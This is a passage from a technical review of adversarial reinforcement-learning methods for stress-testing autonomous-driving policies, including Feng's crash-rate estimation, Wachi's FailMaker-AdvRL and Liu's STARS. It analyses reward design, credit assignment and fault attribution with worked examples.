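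Since the tested policy is a black box, nobody knows the true chance of a crash after each manoeuvre. Feng and colleagues estimated it with surrogate models, which stand in for the tested policy. These were standard formulas for following a car and changing lanes, including the Intelligent Driver Model from the crosswalk test. They used reinforcement learning only for this estimate. In simulated car-following, a crash earns a reward of 1 and a safe state earns 0, so the learned value of a manoeuvre approximates the chance that it leads to a crash. Learning these values took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For other situations, they predicted the next second with the surrogate and used the car-following values from that point on.

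Some later papers describe this work without mentioning a crash rate. Qiu and colleagues list it among methods that use a Deep Q-Network, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to generate "corner cases" that provoke mistakes. *Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes it as generating adversarial traffic scenarios, and *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a paper by Feng and colleagues in almost the same way. The method produces crashes that developers can study, but no car in it learns to maximise them, and the weights cancel the extra probability of each dangerous manoeuvre. A reader who saw only these descriptions could assume that Feng and colleagues trained a car to seek direct collisions, as Behzadan and Munir did.

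Feng and colleagues tested two policies on 400-metre stretches of simulated highway. They continued each test until the margin of error fell to 30% of the estimated crash rate. At 90% confidence, a test in ordinary traffic needs about 30 crashes to reach that precision.

| Tested policy | Miles per crash | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs with the adversary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driving formulas | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 |
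| Trained with reinforcement learning | 1.54 million | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 |

These ratios are rough. When Feng and colleagues repeated the tests ten times with different values of $\varepsilon$, the second policy needed an average of only 2,270 to 9,400 runs, which would make the ratio 15,000 to 62,000. The first policy needed 114,000 to 185,000, for a ratio of about 240 to 390. Part of the variation may come from the stopping rule. It calculates precision from the same runs as the estimate, so a test can stop before a rare crash with a large weight occurs.

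### What the 2023 method removes

The 2021 method uses a fixed $\varepsilon$. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide how likely the adversarial manoeuvre should be at each dangerous moment. Criticality still determines which car acts and what it does. The reward for a run is

$$r(x)=-\,c(x)\,W_\pi(x)\,W_b(x),$$

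where $W_\pi$ is the run's weight under the sampler in training and $W_b$ its weight under the sampler that generated the training data. A run without a crash earns zero, and a crash always earns less than zero. If the new sampler makes a crash 1,000 times as likely as it is in normal traffic, $W_\pi$ is 0.001 and the penalty is small. If it leaves the crash at its natural frequency, $W_\pi$ is 1 and the penalty is 1,000 times larger. Maximising this reward minimises the scatter of the estimated crash rate.

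A sampler that never causes a crash would earn a reward of zero, the highest possible. If the sampler generates its own training data, it can therefore improve its score by avoiding the crashes with the largest penalties. When Feng and colleagues trained a sampler this way, it underestimated the crash rate. They then generated all the training data with a fixed sampler that chose the adversarial manoeuvre with a probability of 1%, so that the sampler being trained could not influence which crashes appeared in the data.

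Rare crashes cause another problem. At most steps, nothing that the surrounding cars do will affect the chance of a crash, so every action has the same expected return $v$. Policy-gradient training, the family that includes PPO, adjusts the policy in proportion to the return times the gradient of the action's log-probability. Averaged over all actions, the adjustment for such a step is

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,v\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)=v\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=v\,\nabla 1=0.$$

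At a noncritical step, a single sampled action still produces a nonzero adjustment, which is pure noise. Feng and colleagues use criticality to decide which steps to keep in the training data. They delete the others and join the ones they keep, so the reward at the end of a run passes directly from one critical step to the one before it.

The effect appeared in a separate experiment that did reward crashes directly, with 20 points each. The adversary controlled the eight cars nearest the tested car. Removing the uncritical steps deleted 99.3% of the data. PPO learned to raise the crash rate when it trained on the remaining 0.7%, but made no progress when it trained on all the data.

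For the crash-rate estimates, the table compares the number of test runs needed to reach the same 30% margin.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained sampler | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
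| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The widely quoted speed-up of 100,000 times comes only from the test tracks, where a real Lincoln with open-source driving software drove among virtual cars whose positions it received by radio. Feng and colleagues replaced the traffic model based on recorded driving with a simpler one, because the original would still have required about 10,000 laps. The 25 million laps used for comparison must be a calculated figure, since nobody drove them, and no independent measurement confirms the estimated crash rate.

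The simulated results are better supported. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic on the 400-metre highway, and the crash rates agreed overall and for each crash type. But at 1.58 crashes per 10 million tests, the ordinary traffic produced only about 37 crashes across several types, too few to detect a moderate error in the rate for any one type.

### A failure type that the sampler misses

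Suppose a tested policy has two failure types, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run, so its true crash rate is 2 in 10,000. The sampler produces the first type in half its runs and never produces the second. Each crash then has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. In 1,000 runs, the tester sees about 500 crashes and estimates

$$\hat P=\frac{500\times0.0002}{1{,}000}=0.0001,$$

which is half the true rate. The standard error is only about 0.000003, so the tester would report a 95% interval of roughly 0.94 to 1.06 in 10,000. The true rate lies more than 30 standard errors away.

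The tester would see no sign of this problem in the data. If the sampler covers everything that happens in normal traffic, the weights of all runs should average 1. The tester could check this, but the average here would be 0.9999, too close to 1 to reveal the problem. The test would also look very efficient, because random driving would need about ten million runs to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 this precisely.

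Mixing in normal driving, as Feng and colleagues do with $\varepsilon$, makes the estimate correct on average over many tests, but most developers run only one, and its result may still be far off. If 10% of the runs are ordinary traffic, the second failure type appears once in 100,000 runs, with a weight of 10. A test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing it, which leaves the estimate at about half the true rate. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single crash of this type adds $10/1{,}000=0.01$ to the estimate, which is 50 times the true rate.

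In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied the 2021 method to simulated overtaking, using a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the tested policy. Some situations were dangerous for the tested policy but not for the surrogate, so the sampler rarely selected them, and the estimate did not converge to the crash rate measured in ordinary traffic.

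A combination of three surrogates, with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles, gave the correct crash rate for all three tested policies and needed 27 to 36 times fewer runs than testing in ordinary traffic. Adjusting the combination to each policy increased the reduction to 43 to 46 times. Both reductions are far smaller than the 500 and 6,000 times achieved in the 2021 highway tests, although overtaking is a different task. The combination also works only if at least one surrogate shares each of the tested policy's weaknesses.

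### Fault and the traffic model

A crash rate counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Feng and colleagues divided the crashes in their 2021 study into five types, including another car hitting the tested car from behind and another car changing lanes into its side. Even the type in which the tested car hits the car ahead includes cases where the car ahead had cut in recklessly. With a rule for assigning fault, a tester could set $c(x)$ to 1 only for failures that are the tested car's fault and estimate their rate with the same formula.

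The weights also depend on the model of normal traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model predicts, crashes that require one cut-in are twice as common as estimated, and crashes that require two independent cut-ins are four times as common. The 2021 model is based on about 186 million data points, recorded ten times a second. If each point is one moment of one car's driving, they cover roughly 350,000 miles at highway speed, less than the average distance between crashes for either tested policy. The data probably contain few of the manoeuvres that matter most. Comparing the adversarial test with ordinary simulated traffic cannot reveal errors in the traffic model, because both use it.

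## Several adversarial cars that must also drive well

Feng and colleagues kept their simulated traffic plausible by allowing only manoeuvres that appear in recordings of real driving. An adversary can also learn to drive plausibly if it has its own journey to complete and loses reward for driving badly. Wachi (2019) used this idea in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* to train one or more cars against a rule-based driving policy. In principle, several cars can cause failures that a single car cannot, for example by boxing in the tested car.

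Wachi designed the method, FailMaker-AdvRL, around four problems:

- Adversaries rewarded only for the tested car's failure simply drive into it.
- With several adversaries on the road, it is often unclear which of them caused the failure and should receive the reward.
- The adversaries learn only at the end of an episode whether the tested car failed, so the reward is sparse.
- If the tested car rarely fails, almost all the experience available for training shows it succeeding.

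### A personal reward and an adversarial one

At step $t$, adversary $i$ receives

$$r_i^t=\hat r_i^t+\alpha\,\bar r_i^t .$$

The adversary receives the personal reward $\hat r_i^t$ for driving well and the adversarial reward $\bar r_i^t$ when the tested car fails. The tester chooses the scaling factor $\alpha$. In the conference talk slides, Wachi explains that the personal reward should discourage unrealistic traffic violations and damage from hitting other cars or objects.

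Suppose an adversary earns 10 points for a clean journey, 5 for one that ends in a crash, and $\alpha$ more if the tested car fails. Ramming works in 98% of episodes and earns $5+0.98\,\alpha$ on average. A subtler attack works in 78% and leaves the adversary undamaged, so it earns $10+0.78\,\alpha$. Ramming earns more than the subtler attack only if $\alpha$ is above 25. But until the adversary learns the subtler attack, its only alternative to ramming is ordinary driving, which earns less than ramming once $\alpha$ exceeds about 5. A value between 5 and 25 could therefore leave training stuck on ramming even though the subtler attack would earn more. Qiu and colleagues count Wachi's method among those whose hand-written rewards require considerable expertise to balance realism against responsibility.

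### Training several cars at once

Even when the tested policy is fixed, an adversary's experience goes out of date because the other adversaries in its environment change as they learn. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to such settings and introduces MADDPG, a version of DDPG for several agents.

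In MADDPG, each agent has a critic, a network that predicts the agent's return from the observations and actions of all the agents, so its predictions can account for changes in the outcome that other agents caused. The critic is needed only during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. Wachi used MADDPG and also gave the critics the tested car's observations and actions. A developer can easily supply these, but an outside tester may not be able to record what the tested car observes.

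### Which adversaries contributed

After an episode in which the tested car fails, Wachi's method re-runs the simulation with fewer adversaries and a fixed random seed. It first runs each adversary alone with the tested car. Any adversary that still makes the tested car fail is a class 1 contributor. It then tries the remaining adversaries in pairs, and the members of any pair that makes the tested car fail are class 2 contributors. It continues with larger groups up to a size $K$ that the tester chooses.

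Suppose there are three adversaries. Car A brakes in front of the tested car, car B drives beside it and blocks the free lane, and car C follows far behind.

| Adversaries in the re-run | Does the tested car fail? |
|---|---|
| A | No |
| B | No |
| C | No |
| A and B | Yes |
| A and C | No |
| B and C | No |

After six re-runs, A and B are class 2 contributors and C receives no adversarial reward. If A had caused the failure alone, the method would have left it out of the pairs and needed only four re-runs, three with single cars and one with B and C. With $N$ adversaries, the number of re-runs is at most

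$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\binom{N}{k},$$

which is 55 for ten adversaries and groups of up to two, and 175 for groups of up to three. Wachi argues that a small $K$ is enough because real accidents usually involve only a few cars. But if a failure requires three adversaries and $K$ is 2, the re-runs identify no contributor, and there is nobody to reward for it.

Credit assignment means dividing a joint result among the agents that produced it. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026), which applies it to teams of language models, compares two common methods. A difference reward measures how much the result drops when one agent is removed. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding an agent over all possible orders of assembling the team.

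In the example, difference rewards need only three re-runs to give A and B full credit and C none. They do worse if A and B could each have caused the failure alone, because removing either car then changes nothing and both get zero, whereas Wachi's method rewards both. The Shapley value gives A and B half the credit each in both cases, but it needs the result for every possible group of cars. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes this requirement as often prohibitive.

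Wachi's procedure does not include a re-run with all the adversaries removed. If the tested car would have hit a rock even with no other cars on the road, every adversary passes the test for a class 1 contributor. Removing one car can also change how the remaining adversaries drive, since they react to one another, so a re-run does not perfectly isolate that car's contribution.

Some later methods avoid the problem. *WorldOcc* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an adversary the collision reward only if that adversary hits the tested car, so there is no joint reward to divide. However, a car that blocks an escape route earns no collision reward when another car makes contact. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) chooses one primary adversary in advance, along with up to two support cars that may restrict the tested car's room to move but must not hit it.

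### When the reward arrives

Once the method has identified the contributors, it spreads the adversarial reward over the steps of the episode. It gives more to steps at which the adversary was close to the tested car, using the contribution function

$$g_i^t=\exp(-\beta\,d_i^t),$$

where $d_i^t$ is the distance between adversary $i$ and the tested car. The biggest contributor, $i^*$, is the one that came closest at any step, chosen from the lowest class that has any members. Its adversarial reward at step $t$ is

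$$\bar r_{i^*}^t=\frac{g_{i^*}^t}{\sum_{t'}g_{i^*}^{t'}},$$

so its rewards add up to 1. Every other contributor receives $w(k)\,g_i^t$ divided by the same sum, where $k$ is its class and $w(k)=0.9^{k-1}$ in Wachi's first experiment.

That experiment used $\beta=2$ in a small two-dimensional world where distances are typically around 1. If A is at distances of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 over three steps, it receives about 0.10, 0.28 and 0.62. If B is at distances of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, it receives 0.48 in total.

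Unlike the distance rewards in adaptive stress testing, this reward gives nothing for coming close unless the tested car fails. It can still reward the wrong moment, because the decisive manoeuvre may come several seconds before the cars are closest. A car that brakes far ahead and starts a chain of reactions gets most of its reward for what happens later. Wachi suggests headway or time to collision as alternative measures.

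### Two memories instead of one

MADDPG learns from batches of stored experience. Wachi divided this memory into episodes in which the tested car succeeded and episodes in which it failed. In the two-dimensional experiment, experience from the failed episodes made up half of each batch for the first 2,500 episodes and three quarters after that.

If the tested car fails in 3.4% of episodes and all episodes are equally long, a random batch of 1,024 samples would contain about 35 from failures. Drawing three quarters of the batch from failures raises that number to 768. But the critics then train on failures far more often than they occur, so they may overestimate the chance of failure in situations that could end either way.

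### Results in a driving simulator

Wachi then tested the method on a coastal road in AirSim, a simulator from Microsoft. The tested car followed a path recorded by a human driver, correcting any deviation, and moved away from the nearest car if it came too close. The adversaries tried to make the tested car crash or arrive very late. Their personal reward depended on their speed and their distance from the same path. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test episodes in which each car failed.

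| Adversaries' training | Tested car, one adversary | Adversary | Tested car, two adversaries | Each adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.0 and 2.0 |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 and 98.2 |
| Both rewards | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 2.5 and 2.9 |
| Both, with split memory | 8.1 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 3.6 and 3.1 |
| Both, with distance-based allocation | 42.3 | 1.8 | 56.7 | 1.7 and 2.1 |
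| Both, with allocation and re-runs | 65.6 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 3.1 and 3.3 |
| Full method | 78.1 | 2.8 | 84.5 | 3.2 and 3.4 |

The adversary without a personal reward failed as often as the tested car, which fits Wachi's explanation that the adversary deliberately rammed it. Adding the personal reward stopped the ramming, but the tested car then failed 5.4% of the time, only slightly more often than it did beside a car trained just to drive well. The full method raised the tested car's failure rate to 78.1%, while the adversary failed no more often than the car trained just to drive well.

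Spreading the reward over the episode by distance produced most of the improvement, adding 37 percentage points with one adversary and 50 with two. Without this change to the reward, the split memory added only a few points, probably because training on more failures helps little when the reward doesn't indicate which actions led to them. On top of the other two parts, the split memory added 12.5 points with one adversary and 15.3 with two.

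With a single adversary, adding re-runs raised the tested car's failure rate from 42.3% to 65.6%, and from 60.8% to 79.6% in the two-dimensional world. This is puzzling, because a single adversary has no other adversaries to share credit with, and a re-run with the same seed should repeat the same episode. Wachi does not explain the increase. The re-runs may not have reproduced the adversary's random exploration, in which case they would have filtered out accidental failures. The increase may also reflect variation between training runs. If that variation can reach about 20 points, the contributions of the re-runs and the split memory are uncertain, and only the distance-based allocation has an effect clearly larger than the variation.

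The results are also weak evidence of teamwork. Adding the second adversary raised the tested car's failure rate by 6.4 points. Two adversaries that each independently caused a failure in 78.1% of episodes would together cause one in 95.2%. Wachi does not report how many failures needed both adversaries, although the re-runs would have shown this.

### An easy car on a simple road

The AirSim test used a two-lane, one-way road without pedestrians or traffic signs. All cars had the same reference path and knew each other's exact state. In a later doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Systems* (Wachi, 2021), Wachi acknowledges that the tested car was easy to defeat and that people could easily have created similar failures by making an adversary drive close to it.

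It also describes the failures as lacking diversity and proposes training several generations of adversaries. After each generation, the method records where the tested car frequently crashed and penalizes the next generation for causing crashes near those places. In a two-dimensional test, an adversary trained without this penalty learned to wait at the tested car's destination, and the standard deviations of the frequent crash locations were only about 0.03 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. After five generations, they were 0.13 and 0.22, but the five generations had five times as many training episodes as the single adversary. As with Corso and colleagues' dissimilar paths, a wider spread does not necessarily mean more failure types.

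### Natural driving and fault

Wachi measures how natural the failures are by how often the adversaries fail. In the AirSim test, an adversary counts as natural if it stays near its path, keeps up its speed and avoids crashing. Meeting these conditions doesn't establish that the tested car was at fault.

In Wachi's published example, the adversary passes the tested car in the left lane, and the tested car hits a rock. If the adversary left plenty of room, the tested policy made a serious mistake by driving into an obstacle to avoid ordinary traffic. But the adversary may have moved towards the tested car and forced it off the road. The adversary would still have finished the episode undamaged and close to its path, with its personal reward almost intact. This is quite plausible, because the shared reference path draws both cars towards the same line.

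The failure rates do not show what caused each failure. With one adversary, in at least 75.3% of episodes the tested car failed and the adversary did not. Most failures were therefore collisions with something other than the adversary or late arrivals, and the table does not separate the two. A tester would have to examine each failure, as do Xiao and colleagues, who check attribution separately from generating the collision.

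### Failures the personal reward discourages

A personal reward can also discourage the adversary from exposing failures that are the tested policy's fault. For example, if an adversary slows down moderately and an inattentive tested car hits it from behind, the tested policy is at fault, but the adversary loses reward for both the collision and the lost time.

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, make this objection in general terms, arguing that the driving reward restricts the adversaries too much and rules out many failures for which the tested car is responsible. They penalise aggressive manoeuvres instead, but did not test the two rewards against each other. Wachi's figures are consistent with the objection. The adversary failed in only 2.8% of episodes, so the two cars can rarely have collided.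 But such collisions may also have been rare because the tested car was good at keeping its distance, or because making it hit a rock was easier for the adversary.

The objection is strongest when the adversary is penalised for every collision, whoever caused it. A tester could remove the penalty when the tested car is at fault, but would then need a rule for deciding fault, which the personal reward was meant to make unnecessary. *MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) also trains several cars with MADDPG, but uses fixed constraints instead of a personal reward. The surrounding cars may not make manoeuvres that would lead them into a collision or off the road. Because these constraints apply to the adversary's actions rather than to how the episode ends, the tested car can still drive into an adversary that is behaving properly.

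## Penalising aggressive driving by the adversaries

Liu and colleagues replaced the personal reward with a penalty for aggressive manoeuvres. Their 2021 method, STARS (Safety Test framework by finding Av-Responsible Scenarios), can train several cars at once, like Wachi's. The adversaries share one neural network, trained with MAPPO. Each adversary observes the positions and velocities of the five nearest vehicles and picks one of five actions: accelerate, slow down, change lane to the left or right, or do nothing.

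### Three charges against earlier adversaries

Liu and colleagues criticise the methods of Behzadan and Munir, Kuutti and colleagues, and the 2021 study by Feng and colleagues. They argue that a single adversary can hardly set up a complex failure, that a reward tied to one kind of crash keeps the adversary from exploring others, and that these methods do not assign responsibility. As a result, many of the collisions are ones the tested car neither caused nor could have avoided.

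All three criticisms apply to Behzadan and Munir, whose adversarial car was rewarded for hitting the tested car. Kuutti and colleagues' reward is also narrow, since it depends on the headway of a follower in a single lane and has no obvious equivalent for a danger in the next lane. The criticism about responsibility applies less to their work, because they limited the lead car's braking so that a careful follower could normally avoid a crash.

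Liu and colleagues write that the study by Feng and colleagues also makes direct collisions the adversary's goal. The background cars in that study do make adversarial manoeuvres against the tested car, but Liu and colleagues do not mention that the purpose was to estimate a crash rate. Their comparison also omits Corso and colleagues, who had put a formal rule for fault into the reward two years earlier.

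### The Hazard Arbitration Reward

Liu and colleagues call their solution the Hazard Arbitration Reward. It has two parts, and they add a small distance reward $r_d$ to speed up training:

$$R=R_C+P_{\text{agg}}+r_d,$$

$$R_C=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the tested car collides}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad
P_{\text{agg}}=\begin{cases}-10.5 & \text{if } |\dot v|>\lambda \text{ or the adversary changes lane}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

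Here $\dot v$ is the adversary's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes, and $\lambda$ is a threshold whose value Liu and colleagues do not give. The collision can be with an adversary or with a background car, so an adversary can earn the 10 points without hitting another car itself.

| What happens in the episode | Adversary's score before the distance reward |
|---|---|
| Collision, no penalised action | 10 |
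| No collision, no penalised action | 0 |
| One lane change, then a collision | −0.5 |
| One lane change, no collision | −10.5 |
| Two lane changes, then a collision | −11 |

Because the penalty is slightly larger than the reward for a collision, a lane change always lowers the total score, even if it is certain to cause a crash. Discounting widens the gap a little. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a crash three steps after the lane change, the score is about −0.8.

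Penalising aggressive driving removes the easiest attack, in which the adversary swerves into the tested car, but it discourages harmless lane changes just as much. Suppose an adversary moves into the tested car's lane 30 metres ahead while driving 5 metres per second slower. If the tested car reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it matches the adversary's speed before the gap shrinks by 5 metres, so a policy that still hits the adversary has made a serious mistake. If the adversary moves in only 2 metres ahead at the same speed difference, the cars collide after 0.4 seconds, before the tested car can react. Both episodes score −0.5, although the tested car could have avoided only the first collision.

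The acceleration threshold $\lambda$ causes a similar problem with braking. If the tested car follows an adversary at 5 metres and hits it when it brakes hard, the tested car is at fault, but the adversary is still penalised if its braking exceeds $\lambda$. The adversary can avoid the penalty by braking more gently, but that may not be enough to cause a crash.

Some collisions that are not the tested car's fault still earn the full reward. Suppose an adversary starts 30 metres behind the tested car in the same lane, travelling 10 metres per second faster. If both cars keep their speed, the adversary hits the tested car after three seconds. It has neither changed lane nor accelerated, so the formula as written gives it 10 points. The same applies if a background car causes the crash.

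The penalty also affects which behaviour the adversary tries. An untrained adversary that picks its five actions equally often changes lane in two of every five decisions. Over 20 decisions, it averages eight lane changes and −84 points, while a collision earns 10 points. Training will therefore quickly suppress lane changes, probably before the adversary has learned how the tested policy reacts to them.

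### An adversary that merges anyway

Yet in one of Liu and colleagues' main examples, an adversary does change lane. The tested car drives on a two-lane main road with one adversary ahead of it. A second adversary comes down a ramp, adjusts its speed and merges at the right moment. The tested car changes lane in response and hits a vehicle slightly behind it in the next lane.

The experiments used a modified version of highway-env, an open-source traffic simulator. In the standard merging road published by the Farama Foundation, the ramp runs beside the main road for 80 metres and ends at an obstacle. A car must change lane to join the main road. At 25 metres per second, it covers this distance in 3.2 seconds, and by default it makes one decision per second, so it has about three chances to merge. The obstacle gives an adversary no reason to merge, because the reward does not penalise the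 adversary for its own crash.

One possible explanation is that the adversaries share their rewards. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a fully cooperative arrangement in which all agents share each agent's reward. With two adversaries, the merging car's −0.5 and the other car's 10 then total 9.5, and merging is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a collision by more than 52.5 percentage points. With three adversaries, the threshold is 35 points. With separate rewards, merging would have to raise the chance by 105 points, which is impossible. Liu and colleagues call the reward function "shared" but also write a separate return for each adversary, so either reading is possible.

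The distance reward could also make merging score higher than staying on the ramp. If merging lets an adversary collect an extra 0.6 points for staying close to the tested car, a merge followed by a crash scores 0.1, while staying on the ramp scores 0. Liu and colleagues state only that this reward is small, but it needs to add just over half a point to have this effect. Alternatively, their program may have exempted merging from the penalty, or the example may show an occasional random lane change.

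### Three roads and four tested policies

The highway test takes place on an endless one-way road with four lanes. All cars start in random positions, and the background cars closest to the tested car become the adversaries, so they can often threaten it without changing lanes. In the merging test, one adversary starts on the ramp and all the other cars start on the main road. In the roundabout test, the tested car approaches a two-lane roundabout on which the adversaries and background cars are already driving.

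Liu and colleagues tested four policies, each prepared separately for each road and designed to avoid collisions while keeping a high speed. Two plan with a simplified model of traffic, and the other two are neural networks trained with reinforcement learning.

Value iteration divides traffic into a limited number of states and calculates the best total reward that the car can expect from each one. It repeats the calculation

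$$V(s)=\max_a\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

until the values stop changing, and the car then takes the action with the highest value. Farama Foundation's *Agent Examples* explains that the simulator's version describes nearby traffic by the predicted time to collision in each lane. It assumes that every other car will keep its speed and its lane, and the page warns that this can cause mistakes. An adversary that slowly speeds up in the next lane violates the assumption without necessarily incurring a penalty.

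Robust value iteration is meant to guard against a wrong model. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain that a robust Markov decision process replaces exact transition probabilities with a set of possible ones. The planner then prepares for the worst of them:

$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr].$$

Suppose overtaking is worth 1 point if the car in the next lane keeps its speed and −10 if that car accelerates, while staying behind is worth 0. Ordinary value iteration assumes the car keeps its speed, so it overtakes. Robust value iteration considers both possibilities and stays behind. It protects only against the possibilities that the developer has included. In eleurent's code library *A collection of Reinforcement Learning agents*, these are given as a list of alternative models.

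The third policy, D3QN (dueling double deep Q-network), uses a neural network to predict the return of every action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Basic networks of this kind tend to overestimate returns, because choosing the highest of several noisy predictions favours those that are too high by chance. The "double" version reduces this error by using one network to choose the action and another to score it. "Dueling" means that the network estimates the value of the situation separately from the advantage of each action. Liu and colleagues trained the fourth policy with PPO. Both policies have the same observations and actions as the adversaries.

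### Success rates with one, two and three adversaries

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the adversaries succeeded.

| Road | Adversaries | Value iteration | Robust value iteration | D3QN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1 | 47.88 | 47.06 | 13.64 | 1.86 |
| Highway | 2 | 76.08 | 74.55 | 27.75 | 2.32 |
| Highway | 3 | 72.75 | 85.49 | 58.24 | 3.67 |
| Merging | 1 | 20.20 | 32.30 | 6.84 | 0 |
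| Merging | 2 | 77.18 | 81.41 | 13.03 | 3.23 |
| Merging | 3 | 87.98 | 90.33 | 30.99 | 4.21 |
| Roundabout | 1 | 12.56 | 13.11 | 8.55 | 1.58 |
| Roundabout | 2 | 19.78 | 27.81 | 7.31 | 9.66 |
| Roundabout | 3 | 25.59 | 27.00 | 20.75 | 11.3 |

The planning policies failed most often. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the policies' coarse representation of traffic, which leads to risky lane changes, so an adversary only has to drive close beside them to cause a failure. The robust version did worse than the ordinary one in seven of the nine comparisons, possibly because its alternative models did not include the adversaries' behaviour.

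PPO did best in every test except the roundabout with two adversaries. Liu and colleagues write that a single adversary found no weakness in PPO, but that is true only of the merging road. They do not report how fast the policies drove, so part of PPO's advantage could come from driving more slowly. The adversaries' training could also have worked less well against it.

Adding adversaries usually raised the success rate, but that alone does not show that they cooperated. One adversary made D3QN fail on the highway in 13.64% of episodes. At that rate, two adversaries acting independently would make it fail in about 25% of episodes, and three in about 36%. The actual rate was 27.75% for two, which is close to the independent rate, and 58.24% for three, which is well above it. Against PPO on the highway, two and three adversaries did worse than independent ones would have.

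The clearest increase is on the merging road, where the rate against value iteration rose from 20.20% with one adversary to 77.18% with two, compared with 36% for independent adversaries. But this may have more to do with where the adversaries started. If the single adversary was the car on the ramp, it had to incur the lane-change penalty to enter the main road, whereas a second adversary started there without a penalty.

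Differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues report standard deviations of up to 0.922, presumably in percentage points, because success rates between 0 and 1 cannot vary that much. A spread of less than one point looks more like repeated tests of the same trained adversaries than separate training runs, which could differ greatly in other experiments.

### Examples of cooperation

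The merging example is the best evidence of teamwork. One adversary occupies the space in front of the tested car while the other closes in from the ramp, so the tested car has to brake or find a safe gap in the next lane. Liu and colleagues argue that a single adversary could hardly arrange this, because several cars must be in the right places at the right time. Unlike Wachi, they did not re-run the episode with one adversary removed, so an ordinary car in front might have been enough.

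The tested car is probably at fault in this example, since it moved into an occupied space. Its input covers the five nearest vehicles, which should have included the car beside it. It may have moved over because of the simulator's standard reward for the merging road. In the Farama Foundation's code, this reward penalises the tested driver whenever a car on the ramp is driving below its target speed. If that car is driving at 20 metres per second and its target is 30, the penalty is about 0.17 per decision, compared with 0.05 for a lane change and 1 for a collision. If Liu and colleagues kept this part of the reward, D3QN had learned to make room for merging cars, and the adversaries exploited this behaviour.

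Two other failures, both on the highway, come from a single training run against D3QN. In one, an adversary drives in front of the tested car and another beside it, and the tested car tries to overtake through the gap between them. In the other, the tested car follows a slower vehicle while two adversaries occupy the next lane, and it fails to slow down and hits the vehicle ahead. Braking would presumably have prevented both crashes.

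These examples seem to contradict Kuutti and colleagues' finding that each run settles on one way of causing collisions. The random starting positions may explain the difference. The adversaries' network chooses its actions according to where the cars are, so one trained network can cause different failures from different starting positions. However, Liu and colleagues do not count how often each failure occurred. The two examples would look the same even if the first failure made up 99% of the adversaries' successes and the second 1%.

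### Fault without a check on each collision

Liu and colleagues treat the success rate as the rate of responsible failures. They define responsibility by common sense and call the tested policy's fault "obvious" in their three examples, but they do not describe a procedure for judging each collision. The penalty discourages aggressive driving but does not prevent it. If two adversaries each make 20 decisions per episode and change lane at random in 1% of them, about 33% of episodes contain at least one lane change. This rate drops to zero if the adversaries always take their most probable action and that action is never a lane change, but Liu and colleagues do not say how they chose actions during testing.

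They also did not train adversaries without the penalty. Comparing the two kinds of adversary, with people or a formal rule judging who was at fault in each collision, would have shown how many more collisions are the tested policy's fault when adversaries are penalised for aggression. They give no crash rate for traffic without adversaries either. This matters most for the planning policies, whose risky lane changes may cause many crashes among ordinary cars too. In that case, the 76% success rate would be due more to the policy than to the adversaries.

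Liu and colleagues suggest adding traffic rules to the reward, and cite Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a source. A rule that accounts for gaps and speeds could penalise the cut-in at 2 metres and allow the one at 30 metres.

### The 2024 version and its reward for novelty

Mu, Liu and colleagues published a later version in 2024 as *Multi-agent vulnerability discovery for autonomous driving policy by finding AV-responsible scenarios*. Qiu and colleagues, who share several members with that team, call it VDARS and say it uses an intrinsic reward for novel failures. An intrinsic reward encourages something other than success at the task, in this case failures unlike those the learner has already caused.

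A common form of novelty reward is $b/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the learner has met the same kind of event, though VDARS may use a different form. Suppose a collision earns 10 points and $b$ is 5. If an adversary has caused one type of failure 100 times and succeeds in 60% of episodes, another attempt earns an average of about $0.6\times(10+0.5)=6.3$ points. A new type that would succeed in only 45% of episodes earns $0.45\times(10+5)=6.75$, so the adversary does better by switching.

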